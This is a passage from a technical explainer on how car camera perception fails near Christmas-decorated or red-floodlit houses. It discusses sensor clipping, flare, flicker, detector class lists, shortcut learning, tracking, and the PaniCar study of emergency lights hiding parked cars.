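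Imatest also proposes a score for each colour, although it had not tested the formulas experimentally. In this example, clipping lowers the red score from 90 to 10 and raises the yellow score from 20 to 100.

Engineers have proposed several changes to the camera's colour filters. In *Optimization of automotive color filter arrays for traffic light color separation*, Weikl, Schroeder and Stechele (2020) found that common car filters did not separate signal colours well enough, and that an optimised filter solved this with a small loss of sensitivity. In *Non-RGB color filter options and traffic signal detection capabilities*, Funatsu, Wang and colleagues (2022) shifted the edge of the red filter to separate red from yellow. Singh and colleagues propose removing the red filter and calculating red as yellow minus green, which they report improves sensitivity and colour accuracy. Others keep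 the Bayer pattern, which an abstract from the conference organiser AutoSens attributes to the poorer colour accuracy of RCCB (red-clear-clear-blue) filters.

Clear filters let red light through, so at the red-lit house three pixels in four would record the wall instead of one in four. But the pixels behind clear filters would clip at least as early as the red ones.

### Flare and flicker

Lens flare occurs when light from a bright source scatters inside the lens and lands on parts of the image where it doesn't belong. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a study of how flare affects detectors near flashing emergency lights, reports that scratches and manufacturing flaws add to flare and that coatings reduce it without eliminating it.

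Flare reduces contrast most in dark parts of the image. Suppose the red channel records a value of 100 for a person and 40 for the hedge behind, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. If flare adds 300 to both, the values become 400 and 340, and the ratio drops to less than 1.2 to 1. Red flare adds little to the green and blue channels, so they keep some contrast if another light, such as the car's headlights, reaches the person.

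LED lamps cause a different problem because many of them switch on and off too fast for people to notice. Oh, Velichko and colleagues (2020), in *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation*, tested a car sensor on a tail light that flashed 100 times a second, with 1 millisecond of light followed by 9 of darkness. The sensor's main exposure lasted 16.6 milliseconds, so it always caught at least one pulse. Its second exposure, for very bright objects, lasted only 0.13 milliseconds and on its own would catch part of a pulse only about 11% of the time.

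Many car cameras combine long and short exposures in this way to capture a wider range of brightness. Without a countermeasure, a lit signal or brake light can vanish from the short exposures, which *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* calls a silent failure that ordinary benchmarks do not reveal. *SoK* (2024), a review of image processing in self-driving cars, notes that many car sensors already include flicker mitigation. This mitigation doesn't remove every effect. With the 16.6-millisecond exposure, the tail light contributes between one and two full pulses, so its recorded brightness can double from one frame to another.

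The frame rate also affects whether a pulsing lamp appears in the image. At 36 frames per second, a lamp that pulses 120 times a second returns to the same point in its cycle every third frame. If the exposure and the pulses were both very short, the lamp would appear lit in at most one frame out of three, and a tracker might drop it or treat it as flashing. Bulbs that stay lit for half of each cycle are much less likely to vanish.

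Most sensors also read the image row by row, so different rows can record a lamp at different points in its cycle. *VDFP* (2026), a paper on filmed screens, describes the resulting light and dark bands and reports that shorter exposures make them worse. A wall under pulsed floodlights could show similar bands.

### Measured effects on recognition

Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, measured how incorrect white balance affects neural networks. They recoloured a standard set of test photographs as if the camera had assumed the wrong lighting, producing 491,010 altered images. Six image classifiers lost 10 to 11 percentage points of accuracy, while two networks that label every pixel lost 2 to 3 points. All eight are old designs, so the sizes of these losses are weak evidence about current systems.

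*Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* (Molloy, Deegan and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 detectors on raw photographs of cars, cyclists and pedestrians while varying eight image-processing steps, including colour saturation, hue and tone mapping. Departing from the default settings made detection worse, by amounts that differed between detectors. But the defaults, which experts tune to please human viewers, aren't the best settings for a machine either. The paper cites two earlier projects that tuned the image processor for a detector instead and raised detection scores by 30% and 33%.

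A more radical option is to give the detector raw sensor data instead of the standard picture. Tesla says it does something like this with its "photon count" processing. The table compares the approaches by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. The *RAWild* row uses a more lenient version of the score, so it can't be compared with the other two rows.

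| Test | Standard picture | Raw data, unadapted | Raw data, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ILLRAW*, Cascade R-CNN detector | 18.4 | 18.1 | 23.3 |
| *ILLRAW*, Deformable DETR detector | 16.6 | 20.5 | 22.3 |
| *RAWild*, 24-bit images from a car sensor | 41.8 | 30.4 | 55.4 |

Raw data helped in all three tests, but reliably only when the researchers added a component designed for it. In one example scene from Wang and colleagues, the detector missed most small objects in the standard image, including traffic lights, while most of the raw-data methods found the majority of them.

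Raw data can also make a detector more sensitive to strange lighting, because no earlier step has evened out the colours. Liu and colleagues trained a detector on raw images and found that its accuracy dropped sharply when they shifted the colour of the light, the exposure or the number of bits. A camera-only car that works from raw data would therefore still need training examples with unusual light.

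None of these experiments used narrow-band red light. Afifi and Brown's colour casts ranged from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin, roughly from a warm indoor bulb to bluish shade, and Liu and colleagues simulated lamps from 2,500 to 20,000 kelvin, with some green or magenta tint. Even at 2,500 kelvin, the formula they use gives green light at 530 nanometres about 42% of the power of red light at 630, while a red LED emits almost no green. The measured losses show that colour casts matter, but a red-lit house is well outside the tested range.

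### What a house across the street could cause

Distant lights can also cause clipping, because the image of a lamp or wall stays equally bright at any distance, as long as it covers at least one pixel. In a camera with a 50-degree view, a 3-centimetre bulb covers a pixel out to about 90 metres if the image is 2,900 pixels across, or about 40 metres if it is 1,280 pixels across. Bulbs on a house across the street could easily appear in the image with white or yellow cores, and they could also flicker.

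Cameras can also pick up fainter light, such as reflections. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Ewecker, Asan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that detected oncoming cars from the glow of their headlights on guardrails before the cars came into view. Red light from the house could likewise show up on a wet road or a parked car.

A person loses contrast with a wall only if red floodlights outshine every other light on both. That is plausible for someone standing close to the house. The car's white headlights also light a person in the road ahead, adding green and blue light for the camera to record. They help less with someone who is still off to one side.

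Flare depends on how much light enters the lens, which falls with the square of the distance from the source. A floodlight 40 metres away delivers a sixteenth as much light as the same floodlight at 10 metres. Floodlights that point at the wall send little light directly towards the road, so strong flare from across the street is unlikely unless someone has aimed one outwards.

A white-balance error is also unlikely until the house fills much of the picture. In a 50-degree view, a house 12 metres wide takes up about 13% of the frame's width at 100 metres and 43% at 30 metres. If the car is at a T-junction, facing the house from 15 metres away, the house takes up 86%.

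## Why a detector reports a traffic light or a person that is not there

Even when the camera records the red-lit house without clipping or colour casts, the detector may report a traffic light on the gutter and a pedestrian on the lawn. These errors come from how engineers define the detector's task and from the examples they train it on.

### Every answer comes from a list

A detector can report only the classes on a list that its developers fixed before training. The list for a driving system might contain cars, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians, traffic lights and road signs, but probably not strings of bulbs or inflatable snowmen. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) explains that a detector either ignores an object from outside its list or reports it as one of the listed classes with a score above the threshold. The paper cites a 2020 study by Dhamija and colleagues,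 which found that these false reports often come "with very high confidence".

The way a detector calculates its scores helps explain this. Many detectors compute a raw score for each class and one for "background", then turn the raw scores into shares that add up to 1. The usual formula, called softmax, raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their sum. The table applies softmax to invented raw scores for a red bulb.

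| Possible answer | Raw score | Share | Share if the list also had "decorative light" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Background | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Vehicle | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Decorative light | 4.0 | not on the list | 0.82 |

The bulb is only a fair match for a traffic light, but the detector gives "traffic light" a share of 0.61 because every other class on the list matches worse. Other detectors score each class separately, so a raw score of 2.0 becomes 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, regardless of the other classes' scores.

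The detector should classify a red bulb as background, the class for everything that nobody labelled. It learns what background looks like from its training images, which are full of brick, hedges and sky. If those images also include decorated houses with no boxes around the bulbs, each bulb detected as a traffic light counts as an error, and training lowers that detection's score. Without such examples, the detector has not learned that red bulbs are background.

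Adding a catch-all class can reduce false detections. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) tested YOLO World, a detector that takes a list of words in place of fixed classes, on farm images. The paper reports that adding an empty entry to the list absorbed many weak matches, and that the detector produced substantially more false positives without that entry. So even a detector that accepts any word still compares each image region with a list. For street scenes, *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) proposes a single extra class for unknown objects, which the detector learns from artificial objects made with an image generator. A snowman could then be labelled "unknown", though the planner would still have to decide whether to brake for it.

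Whether a detector mislabels an unfamiliar object or misses it depends partly on how much the object resembles a class the detector was trained on. Montoya and colleagues trained detectors on 20 everyday classes and tested them on objects outside those classes. The detectors more often mislabeled an object when it was closely related to one of the classes, as a fox is to a dog. They mostly ignored objects that resembled none of the classes. In an older benchmark, a detector trained on driving scenes detected nothing in between 45% and 59% of the images of objects outside its training classes.

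A detector may report an inflatable snowman as a person because its head, arms and scarf make it look like a pedestrian. It will probably ignore a giant inflatable pumpkin, which does not resemble a person. Ignoring the pumpkin is correct while it is on the lawn, but dangerous if the wind has blown it into the road.

### What training rewards

Training consists of adjusting the detector's internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, writes the objective for a common detector as

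θ₀ = arg min over θ of Σ L(xₖ, yₖ, θ)

Here xₖ is a training image, yₖ its labels, θ the parameters, and L the loss, a number that grows as the detector's predictions get worse. The goal of training is to find the parameters that give the smallest total loss. Dividing the total by the number of images gives the average loss, which is smallest for the same parameters.

Training that minimizes average loss can leave a serious error on a rare scene. Suppose a training set of one million images includes ten decorated houses, and the detector gives a red bulb at each house a traffic-light score of 0.9. Under a standard loss formula, each error adds −ln(1 − 0.9), or about 2.3, for a total of 23. A change that lowers the loss on every other image by just 0.0001 reduces the total by about 100. If the detector can't both make this change and correct the ten errors, training will favor the change.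 If the set contains no decorated houses, the loss doesn't directly limit the score the detector gives their bulbs.

Familiar surroundings can raise the score further. Networks trained only on familiar data are typically overconfident on unfamiliar data, according to *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). One reason is that they learn to recognize a class partly by its background, so a new object in front of a similar background triggers the same response. A bulb hanging above a pavement near a junction, beside a real signal, is in the kind of place where traffic lights appeared in the training images.

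*A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) found the same overconfidence in detectors adapted to new tasks with a few examples. The detectors' accuracy fell when the test included images with none of the target objects, and it fell more for detectors trained on fewer examples. A carmaker has far more than a few pictures of traffic lights, but it may have few of red-lit houses.

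### Unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar appearances

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) uses probability to define corner cases. If x is an image, y its correct label, and P the distribution of the training data, a scene is a corner case when P(x, y) ≈ 0, meaning that the training data contain practically nothing like it.

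- **An unfamiliar object** (a semantic corner case) is a new thing in an otherwise ordinary picture. The label is missing from training, so P(y) ≈ 0. The part of the image that shows the object is also new, so P(x_part) ≈ 0, but the image as a whole is not: P(x_whole) > 0.
- **An unfamiliar appearance** (a covariate corner case) is a known thing in a picture that looks unlike the training images. Here P(x) ≈ 0 for the whole image, but P(y) > 0.

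Decorations mainly belong to the first kind. An inflatable snowman on an ordinary lawn in ordinary light is a new object in a familiar scene. Red floodlighting mainly belongs to the second, because a pedestrian in red light still fits a label on the list, "pedestrian". A house with both is what Schmidt and colleagues call a combined case, in which the label and the image are both new.

The second definition concerns the whole image, so it only partly fits a red-lit house. From 100 metres away, the house fills only a small part of the frame, and its floodlit wall is more like a new object in a familiar night street. At the end of a T-junction, the house fills most of the frame, and the scene fully meets the definition of an unfamiliar appearance.

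The two forms need different remedies. For the snowman, no class on the list is correct, so the detector needs a new class or training images that teach it to treat inflatables as background. For the person in red light, the right class already exists, and the detector needs training images of people in more kinds of light. Schmidt and colleagues used artificial fog to measure how an unfamiliar appearance affects accuracy. On a 100-point measure of how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, one network that labels every pixel scored 75.8 in light fog and 68.5 in the densest fog they tried. Red floodlighting changes colours much more than fog does.

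Under these definitions, a scene stops being a corner case once the training data cover it. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an earlier scheme listed traffic jams as anomalies, although BMW and Daimler sell automated systems that work only in traffic jams. A red-lit house is therefore a corner case only for cars whose training data don't cover it.

### Shortcuts

A detector needs only some rule that gives the right labels on its training images, and it can find one without learning what a traffic light is. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model picks up a rule that works in training but fails when conditions change. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) traces this usage to a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues.

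In ordinary driving at night, a small glowing red disc above car height and close to a junction is very often a traffic light. A detector can lower its loss by relying on colour, glow and height, without checking for a pole or a housing. The bulbs on the gutter have all three. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies below tested it on bulbs.

The best-known evidence for shortcuts comes from experiments on texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (2025) recounts that networks mostly identified the objects by texture, while people identified them by shape, and that the networks became more robust after training on pictures with altered textures.

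Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute that reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). In the 2019 pictures, the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture more weight. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories and tested 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

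| Share of original accuracy kept | Cut into 9 pieces and shuffled | Cut into 36 pieces and shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older network depended most on local shape, the outlines of small parts. A snowman's painted face or gloved arm could supply such parts even though the whole figure is obviously not a person. With better training, the same network kept more than twice as much accuracy after the finest shuffling, and CLIP came close to people on every test. Old results about texture therefore need to be retested before they are applied to current systems.

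Colour barely mattered for these photographs, but it may matter more for traffic lights. Burgert and colleagues ran the same tests on medical images and found that most of those networks lost a lot of accuracy without colour, because colour helps with diagnosis. How much a network relies on a cue depends on how useful that cue is during training. Red and green signals differ mainly in colour and position, so a traffic-light detector is likely to rely on colour.

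Newer designs also learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) planted artificial shortcuts in four small image collections. Vision transformers, the design behind many recent models, relied on them most, and older convolutional networks least. The CLIP model that scored well is also a vision transformer, so the training data may matter more than the design. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) describes networks that rely on a few of the fine or coarse patterns that make up an image, a kind of shortcut that a person could hardly notice.

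The false causes for braking that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy warned about are also shortcuts, which link a scene to an action. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that an end-to-end planner might learn to slow down near a particular building façade because drivers in the recordings often slowed there. To look for such shortcuts in a finished planner, its method removes one detected object at a time and measures how far the planned path moves. It then uses the object's position, speed and class to check whether the object could physically affect the car. If removing an object moves the path even though the object could not affect the car, that is evidence of a shortcut.

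They applied the method to SparseDrive, a research planner. On average, relevant road users influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. But in some frames, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as far as a real cause did. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the usual error score by less than 0.1 metres, so a planner can do well on that score whether or not it relies on them.

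The audit would be less useful at the red-lit house. It removes objects the planner represents separately, and a red glow on a wall may not be one of them. Its physical check also relies on the system's own detections, so if the software places a phantom pedestrian in the car's path, the check will treat the phantom as a good reason to brake.

### Traffic lights at night

Red bulbs could confuse a traffic-light recogniser for much the same reason that tail lights and street lamps do. *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) reports that older software searched for patches of the right colour and was prone to false alarms from brake lights, reflections and pedestrian signals. Neural networks do better, but darkness hides much of what they could use to tell traffic lights from other lamps.

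In *LightFormer*, Ming, Berrio and colleagues (2023) trained a network to judge from ten successive images whether a car may go straight on or turn left. By day, its accuracy was at least 93%. At night, the outline of the signal's housing vanished, which left colour as the only clue, and street lamps interfered with the colour. The first version scored between 44% and 54% on F1, a measure that counts both false and missed answers, which is about as well as guessing would have done.

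The researchers then changed the last stage of the network to store 20 typical patterns for each answer instead of one, and the night scores rose to about 97%. This is good evidence that a bad result at night can come from a model's design as well as from the picture, though the test was small (the published percentages are consistent with a set of 257 samples). The improved network recognised every "go" sample but misread 6.6% of the "stop" samples as "go", which is the more dangerous error.

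Ming and colleagues also show two night scenes in which the network still output "stop" when the signals allowed the car to go. They attribute the errors to tail lights, street lamps and headlights, which made the network focus on the wrong part of the image. They consider the problem hard to solve in software because the image has lost so much detail. A row of red bulbs would add more lights of the same kind.

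*Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) introduced a set of night images with 41 classes, including some for distracting objects that are not traffic signs. Models trained on daytime images failed on these night images, but training on the new set restored their performance.

### Five frames in a row

Suppose a tracker waits for five matching frames in a row before it accepts a detection. If ordinary errors occur in 1% of frames at a given spot, independently of the other frames, the chance of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. At 36 frames per second, the tracker would accept a false detection there about once in 77,000 hours of driving.

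If the detector misreads a bulb on the house as a traffic light in 90% of frames, the chance of five errors in a row is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Two seconds of approach contain 14 separate groups of five frames, and the chance that none of these groups is all errors is about 4 in a million. The tracker will almost certainly accept the false traffic light.

The average error rate does not show whether a detector's errors are random or concentrated in a few scenes. Two detectors could both err in 1% of frames, the first at random and the second only in 1 scene in 90, where it misreads 90% of frames. If five frames are taken from a randomly chosen scene, the second detector is about 66 million times as likely to get all five wrong.

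The tracker that Wu and colleagues built for the University of Toronto's self-driving car starts a track after two successive detections. Their stated assumption is that false detections are sparse and unlikely to keep appearing in the same place. A bulb fixed to a gutter breaks that assumption because it can cause the same false detection in frame after frame.

The system's next stage also fails to correct the error when a red bulb is mistaken for a traffic light. It uses a hidden Markov model, which combines the latest detection with the known order of signal colours to estimate a light's true state. The model can correct a single frame in which a red light looks green, but it has no state for an object that is not a traffic light. Steady red detections from a bulb therefore raise the probability the model assigns to a red traffic light.

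Waiting for more frames would do more harm than good. Some systems report whichever colour was most common in recent frames. With a window of 36 frames, such a filter would take half a second to register a change in a real signal, and it would still report the bulb as red, because red was the top result in 90% of the frames. Ming and colleagues' first network used ten images and still failed at night.

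The 90% figure is invented, and the true rate could fall as the car gets closer and the gutter and the rest of the string become clear. If it fell quickly enough, the track would end before the car braked hard. The later pictures help in that case because they add information that repeats of the same misleading view would not.

### Would more data or larger models solve it?

The case for more data is strong, at least for common decorations. A fleet of a million cars passes decorated houses every December, and the drivers almost never stop for the bulbs. A network that imitates these drivers learns not to stop either, without anyone labeling the bulbs or adding a "decorative light" category. If such scenes also appear often enough in training to affect the average loss, the shortcut of braking for a red glow no longer lowers that loss.

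Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015) describes how the company invited employees' children in Halloween costumes to gather around its parked cars, to give the sensors and software practice at recognising them.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo study that used 500,000 hours of driving, found that performance improved as a power law of the computing used in training. Results also improved in closed-loop tests, where the model's actions affect what happens next. The study tested movement prediction and path planning, but not whether a camera system recognises objects.

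Under a power law, each further improvement also takes more computing. With an illustrative exponent of −0.1, ten times the computing would lower the loss by about 21%, and halving the loss would take about 1,000 times the computing. Because the loss is an average, it could fall steadily while the error on a rare kind of house stayed the same.

Useful training examples are rare, by Tesla's own estimates. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reported in January that Elon Musk said Tesla needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". The total was then near 7.3 billion. Musk has also said that only one mile in 10,000 is useful for training, according to Teslarati, which would make a million of the 10 billion miles useful. A later Electrek article about Tesla's 10-billion-mile total called data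 on this scale valuable but noted that not all of it is equal.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, argues for targeting specific failures. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes tools that search for rare failures and use generated scenes to train the driving system to handle them. This seems more promising for red-lit houses than waiting for the fleet to drive past enough of them, provided that someone thinks to request scenes with red-lit houses.

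Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, might also reduce false detections. Their training captions mention Christmas lights and lawn inflatables, so they don't depend on a driving dataset to learn what these things are. CLIP's near-human results are consistent with this, as are some of the results in *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025). On real images where the object in question was absent, six small models gave wrong answers at most 9% of the time, compared with 13% for people. However, the same models sometimes missed a pedestrian within 20 metres, which is a worse error than a false alarm.

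Larger driving models that produce explanations in words still report objects that are not there. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in a simulator. In the pedestrian scenes, 60–72% of ORION's outputs mentioned things that were not there, even though it had trained on data from the same simulator. The figure was 3–21% for NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models, which had trained on real roads. When outputs mentioned a traffic light at medium distance, ORION's gave the right colour 54–70% of the time, while the Alpamayo models' did so more than 80% of the time in most conditions.

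One simulator result resembles the decorated-house problem. On an empty suburban road, the newer Alpamayo model described speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its explanation with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. The nonexistent obstacles had stopped the car, and the model had described them because the simulator's computer graphics were unfamiliar to it. It may do much better on a real street.

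Even a model that describes a scene correctly may still drive incorrectly. Nguyen and colleagues replaced ORION's explanation with the word "depicts" repeated over and over, and the planned path became shorter at 90% of steps. A model like that could write "Christmas lights on a house" and brake anyway. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which accuracy on questions about causes did not correlate with accuracy in predicting the car's path, and considers shortcut learning an open problem for end-to-end driving. These models' confidence scores are also an unreliable guide to their errors. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found no model that did consistently well on both accuracy and the reliability of its confidence.

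Waymo, which has more driverless experience than its rivals, does not expect scale alone to be enough. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models with trillions of parameters hallucinate. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that a car needs several kinds of sensor. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a service that uses several kinds of sensor, and Tesla has a similar interest in the opposite argument.

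None of these studies measured how often a detector misreads decorated houses as its training data grow. A direct test would set aside photographs of such houses, train the same detector on larger and larger collections, and count false traffic lights and pedestrians at each size. On the evidence so far, more data will probably prevent errors on ordinary strings of Christmas bulbs, because they are common and the correct response is always the same. Scenes that combine red floodlights, inflatables and a real pedestrian are much rarer, and a detector that handles each one separately might still fail on the combination.

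A detector can also mistake an inflatable lawn figure for a person. Waymo has published video of people dancing on a street corner in inflatable dinosaur suits, and a safe car must treat them as pedestrians. But the more firmly a detector learns that an inflatable dinosaur can be a person, the more likely it is to report an empty one on a lawn as a pedestrian. The two may look identical in a single frame. Waymo's cars can proceed more cautiously when their software recognises something strange. This causes some needless slowing but helps them avoid hitting a person in a costume.

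## Why a detector misses what is there under flashing or coloured light

Strong light close to an object makes a detector more likely to miss it. Missing a real person can be fatal, whereas mistaking an inflatable figure for a person usually delays the car by a few seconds. The best measurements of this effect come from emergency vehicles, whose flashing lamps can push a detector's score for an ordinary parked car below the detection threshold.

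Feldman and colleagues, who call this effect PaniCar, wanted to explain a series of crashes. Between 2018 and 2021, Teslas using the company's Autopilot driver assistance hit about 16 stationary emergency vehicles, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, a reprinted WIRED article. Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, told WIRED that he suspected the lights because ambulances, police cars and fire engines differ in shape and size. But these vehicles also have in common that they stop in lanes where other traffic is moving, and the experiments tested only the lights.

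### Scores that pulse with the lamp

The team filmed parked cars with seven commercial driver-assistance cameras: one from a 2023 Tesla Model 3, one from an unnamed "manufacturer C", and five dashcams with features such as lane-departure or collision warnings. They then ran the footage through four freely available detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN). They did not use the camera makers' own software.

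For the Tesla test, the team put a red-and-blue flashing lamp on the roof of a white Honda Civic and filmed the car for 30 seconds, with the lamp off for the first 15. While the lamp was off, the detectors consistently scored the car above 0.9. Once it began to flash, the scores fluctuated, and those of YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN dipped below 0.4. In two frames from a longer recording with the Tesla's camera, SSD scored the car at 0.98 with the lamp off and 0.03 with it on. The researchers apparently chose the second frame for its low score, so this drop may be much larger than usual. Recordings from the other cameras and from a smartphone showed the same general pattern.

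To check that the lamp caused the dips, Feldman and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, to each detector's scores. With the lamp flashing, all four sets of scores had a peak at about 1.3 hertz (cycles per second). With the lamp off, the peak disappeared. A light sensor pointed at the lamp in a laboratory recorded a peak at the same frequency.

This is strong evidence that the lamp causes the score to change, but there is less evidence for how. Feldman and colleagues attribute the dips to lens flare, which changes the car's colours in the image, but they show this change in only two frames.

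### How often the car disappeared

A detector's confidence score can rise and fall with a flashing light without dropping below the detection threshold. To count how often a detector misses a car, the team filmed one with a blue lamp and a red-and-blue lamp, each running seven flash patterns. Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames with the blue lamp, but about 20% of its scores fell below 0.4 with the red-and-blue lamp.

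Red light looks worse than blue in these figures, but the two lamps were different products with different flash patterns. In an appendix, the researchers compared red, yellow and blue lamps on a grey Ford Fiesta, five metres from a phone camera. All three made Faster R-CNN's scores much less stable, and the colour made no difference.

With a threshold of 0.4, the detector would still find the car in four out of five frames under the red-and-blue lamp, and a tracker should be able to bridge short gaps. If the misses came in one burst per cycle at 1.3 hertz, each burst would last about 0.15 seconds, or five to six frames at 36 frames per second. Feldman and colleagues tried three trackers, including ByteTrack, and report that none compensated for the lost detections. However, their published curves plot confidence scores, which kept dipping with a tracker in place. ByteTrack can continue an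 existing track with low-scoring boxes, so a low score doesn't prove that it lost the car. Measuring how long each track lasted would give better evidence.

In the remaining experiments, the team used the phone camera and changed one condition at a time. The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN.

| Condition | Range tested | Result with the lamp flashing |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding light | Bright daylight to darkness | Lowest score 0.95 in daylight, 0.59 in darkness |
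| Lamp colour | Red, yellow, blue | No difference |
| Car colour | White, silver, yellow, red | Same 1.3 hertz rhythm in all four |
| Distance | 3 to 30 metres | Best at 10 metres, worse nearer and farther |
| Exposure time | 1/500 to 1/30 of a second | Less stable with longer exposures |
| Sensor sensitivity (ISO) | 300 to 3200 | More stable at higher settings |
| Frame rate | 24 to 120 per second | No difference |

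With the lamp off, all four detectors kept high scores as the daylight faded. They became unstable only when the lamp flashed in the dark. Even then, the lowest score in this series was 0.59, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would still keep the detection. The same detector's score fell below 0.4 on footage from the Tesla's camera, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the equipment and the lamp.

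At three metres, the lamp saturated much of the image. At 30 metres, the car filled less than 1% of the frame and the lamp's glare hid it. In the worst frames at both distances, the detector missed the car. The team did not test longer distances, although a car at 110 km/h needs about 60 metres to stop even under hard braking.

Shorter exposures and higher sensitivity both steadied the scores, so adjusting these settings may be a partial remedy. But a shorter exposure also makes a camera more likely to miss the pulses of an LED traffic signal.

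### Caracetamol

Feldman and colleagues tried four published flare-removal methods on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles, and all four lowered Faster R-CNN's average score. The detector averaged 0.63 without flare removal and at most 0.59 with it. Three of the methods also took more than 40 milliseconds per frame, which is too slow for a camera running at 36 frames per second, or one frame every 28 milliseconds.

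The team's own system, Caracetamol (from "car" and "paracetamol"), handles each frame in four steps:

1. A filter network removes flare from the frame. It learned to do this from about 1,000 pictures with emergency lights and 1,000 without.
2. A retrained copy of the detector processes the filtered frame. Its training set included about 27,500 night-time street scenes with artificial red or blue flashes.
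3. The original detector processes the unfiltered frame.
4. A final component merges the two sets of detections, so Caracetamol keeps everything the original detector found.

The next table shows how the retraining and the filter affected scores on the YouTube videos.

| Detector | Version | Average score | Scores above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Original | 0.50 | 51% |
| YOLO | Retrained | 0.54 | 89% |
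| YOLO | Retrained, with filter | 0.71 | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | Original | 0.63 | 71% |
| Faster R-CNN | Retrained | 0.80 | 91% |
| Faster R-CNN | Retrained, with filter | 0.81 | 95% |
| SSD | Original | 0.49 | 47% |
| SSD | Retrained | 0.40 | 27% |
| SSD | Retrained, with filter | 0.56 | 56% |

Nearly all of Faster R-CNN's gain came from retraining. YOLO benefited from both retraining and the filter, while SSD got worse with retraining alone and improved only modestly with the filter added. YOLO's scores also became more uniform, and the share of scores above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. At a threshold of 0.8, the retrained and filtered detector would miss more cars on its own than the original does, so it matters that Caracetamol also keeps the original's detections.

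All these results concern real cars. Feldman and colleagues did not count phantom detections, although merging the output of two detectors can keep the false detections of both. Their timings are also incomplete. YOLO with the filter took 26 milliseconds per frame on the slower of two graphics cards, but Caracetamol runs two detectors and this figure covers only one.

### From a flashing lamp to a steady red wall

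The floodlights on the house in the running example shine steadily, which could make a missed person either more or less likely. A flashing lamp leaves moments in each cycle when the car shows up clearly, and those frames make it easier to keep tracking the car. Under constant red light, successive frames look much the same, so a detector that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next. But the camera's automatic exposure has time to settle under steady light, which it can't do when a lamp keeps flashing.

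The position of the lights makes the house less of a problem. In most of the experiments with the phone, the lamp sat on the car, five metres from the camera. The house stands off the road and its floodlights point at a wall, so they cause much less flare. Decorative bulbs would blink in a similar rhythm to the lamp, but ordinary ones are far dimmer.

A pedestrian's score may also start closer to the detection threshold than a car's. In the series from daylight to darkness, the lowest score for the car fell from 0.95 to 0.59. If a pedestrian started at 0.80, the same drop of 0.36 would leave a score of 0.44, below a threshold of 0.5. Feldman and colleagues measured only cars, so the drop for a pedestrian could be smaller or larger.

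PaniCar's colour test suggests that flare from a red lamp is no worse than flare from a blue one. The test doesn't cover the loss of contrast when only red light falls on a person and the wall behind them, because that loss comes from the colour itself. PaniCar is therefore good evidence that a bright lamp can hide an object the detector would otherwise find easily, but only weak evidence about detecting a person in front of a red-lit wall.

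### Reflective clothing

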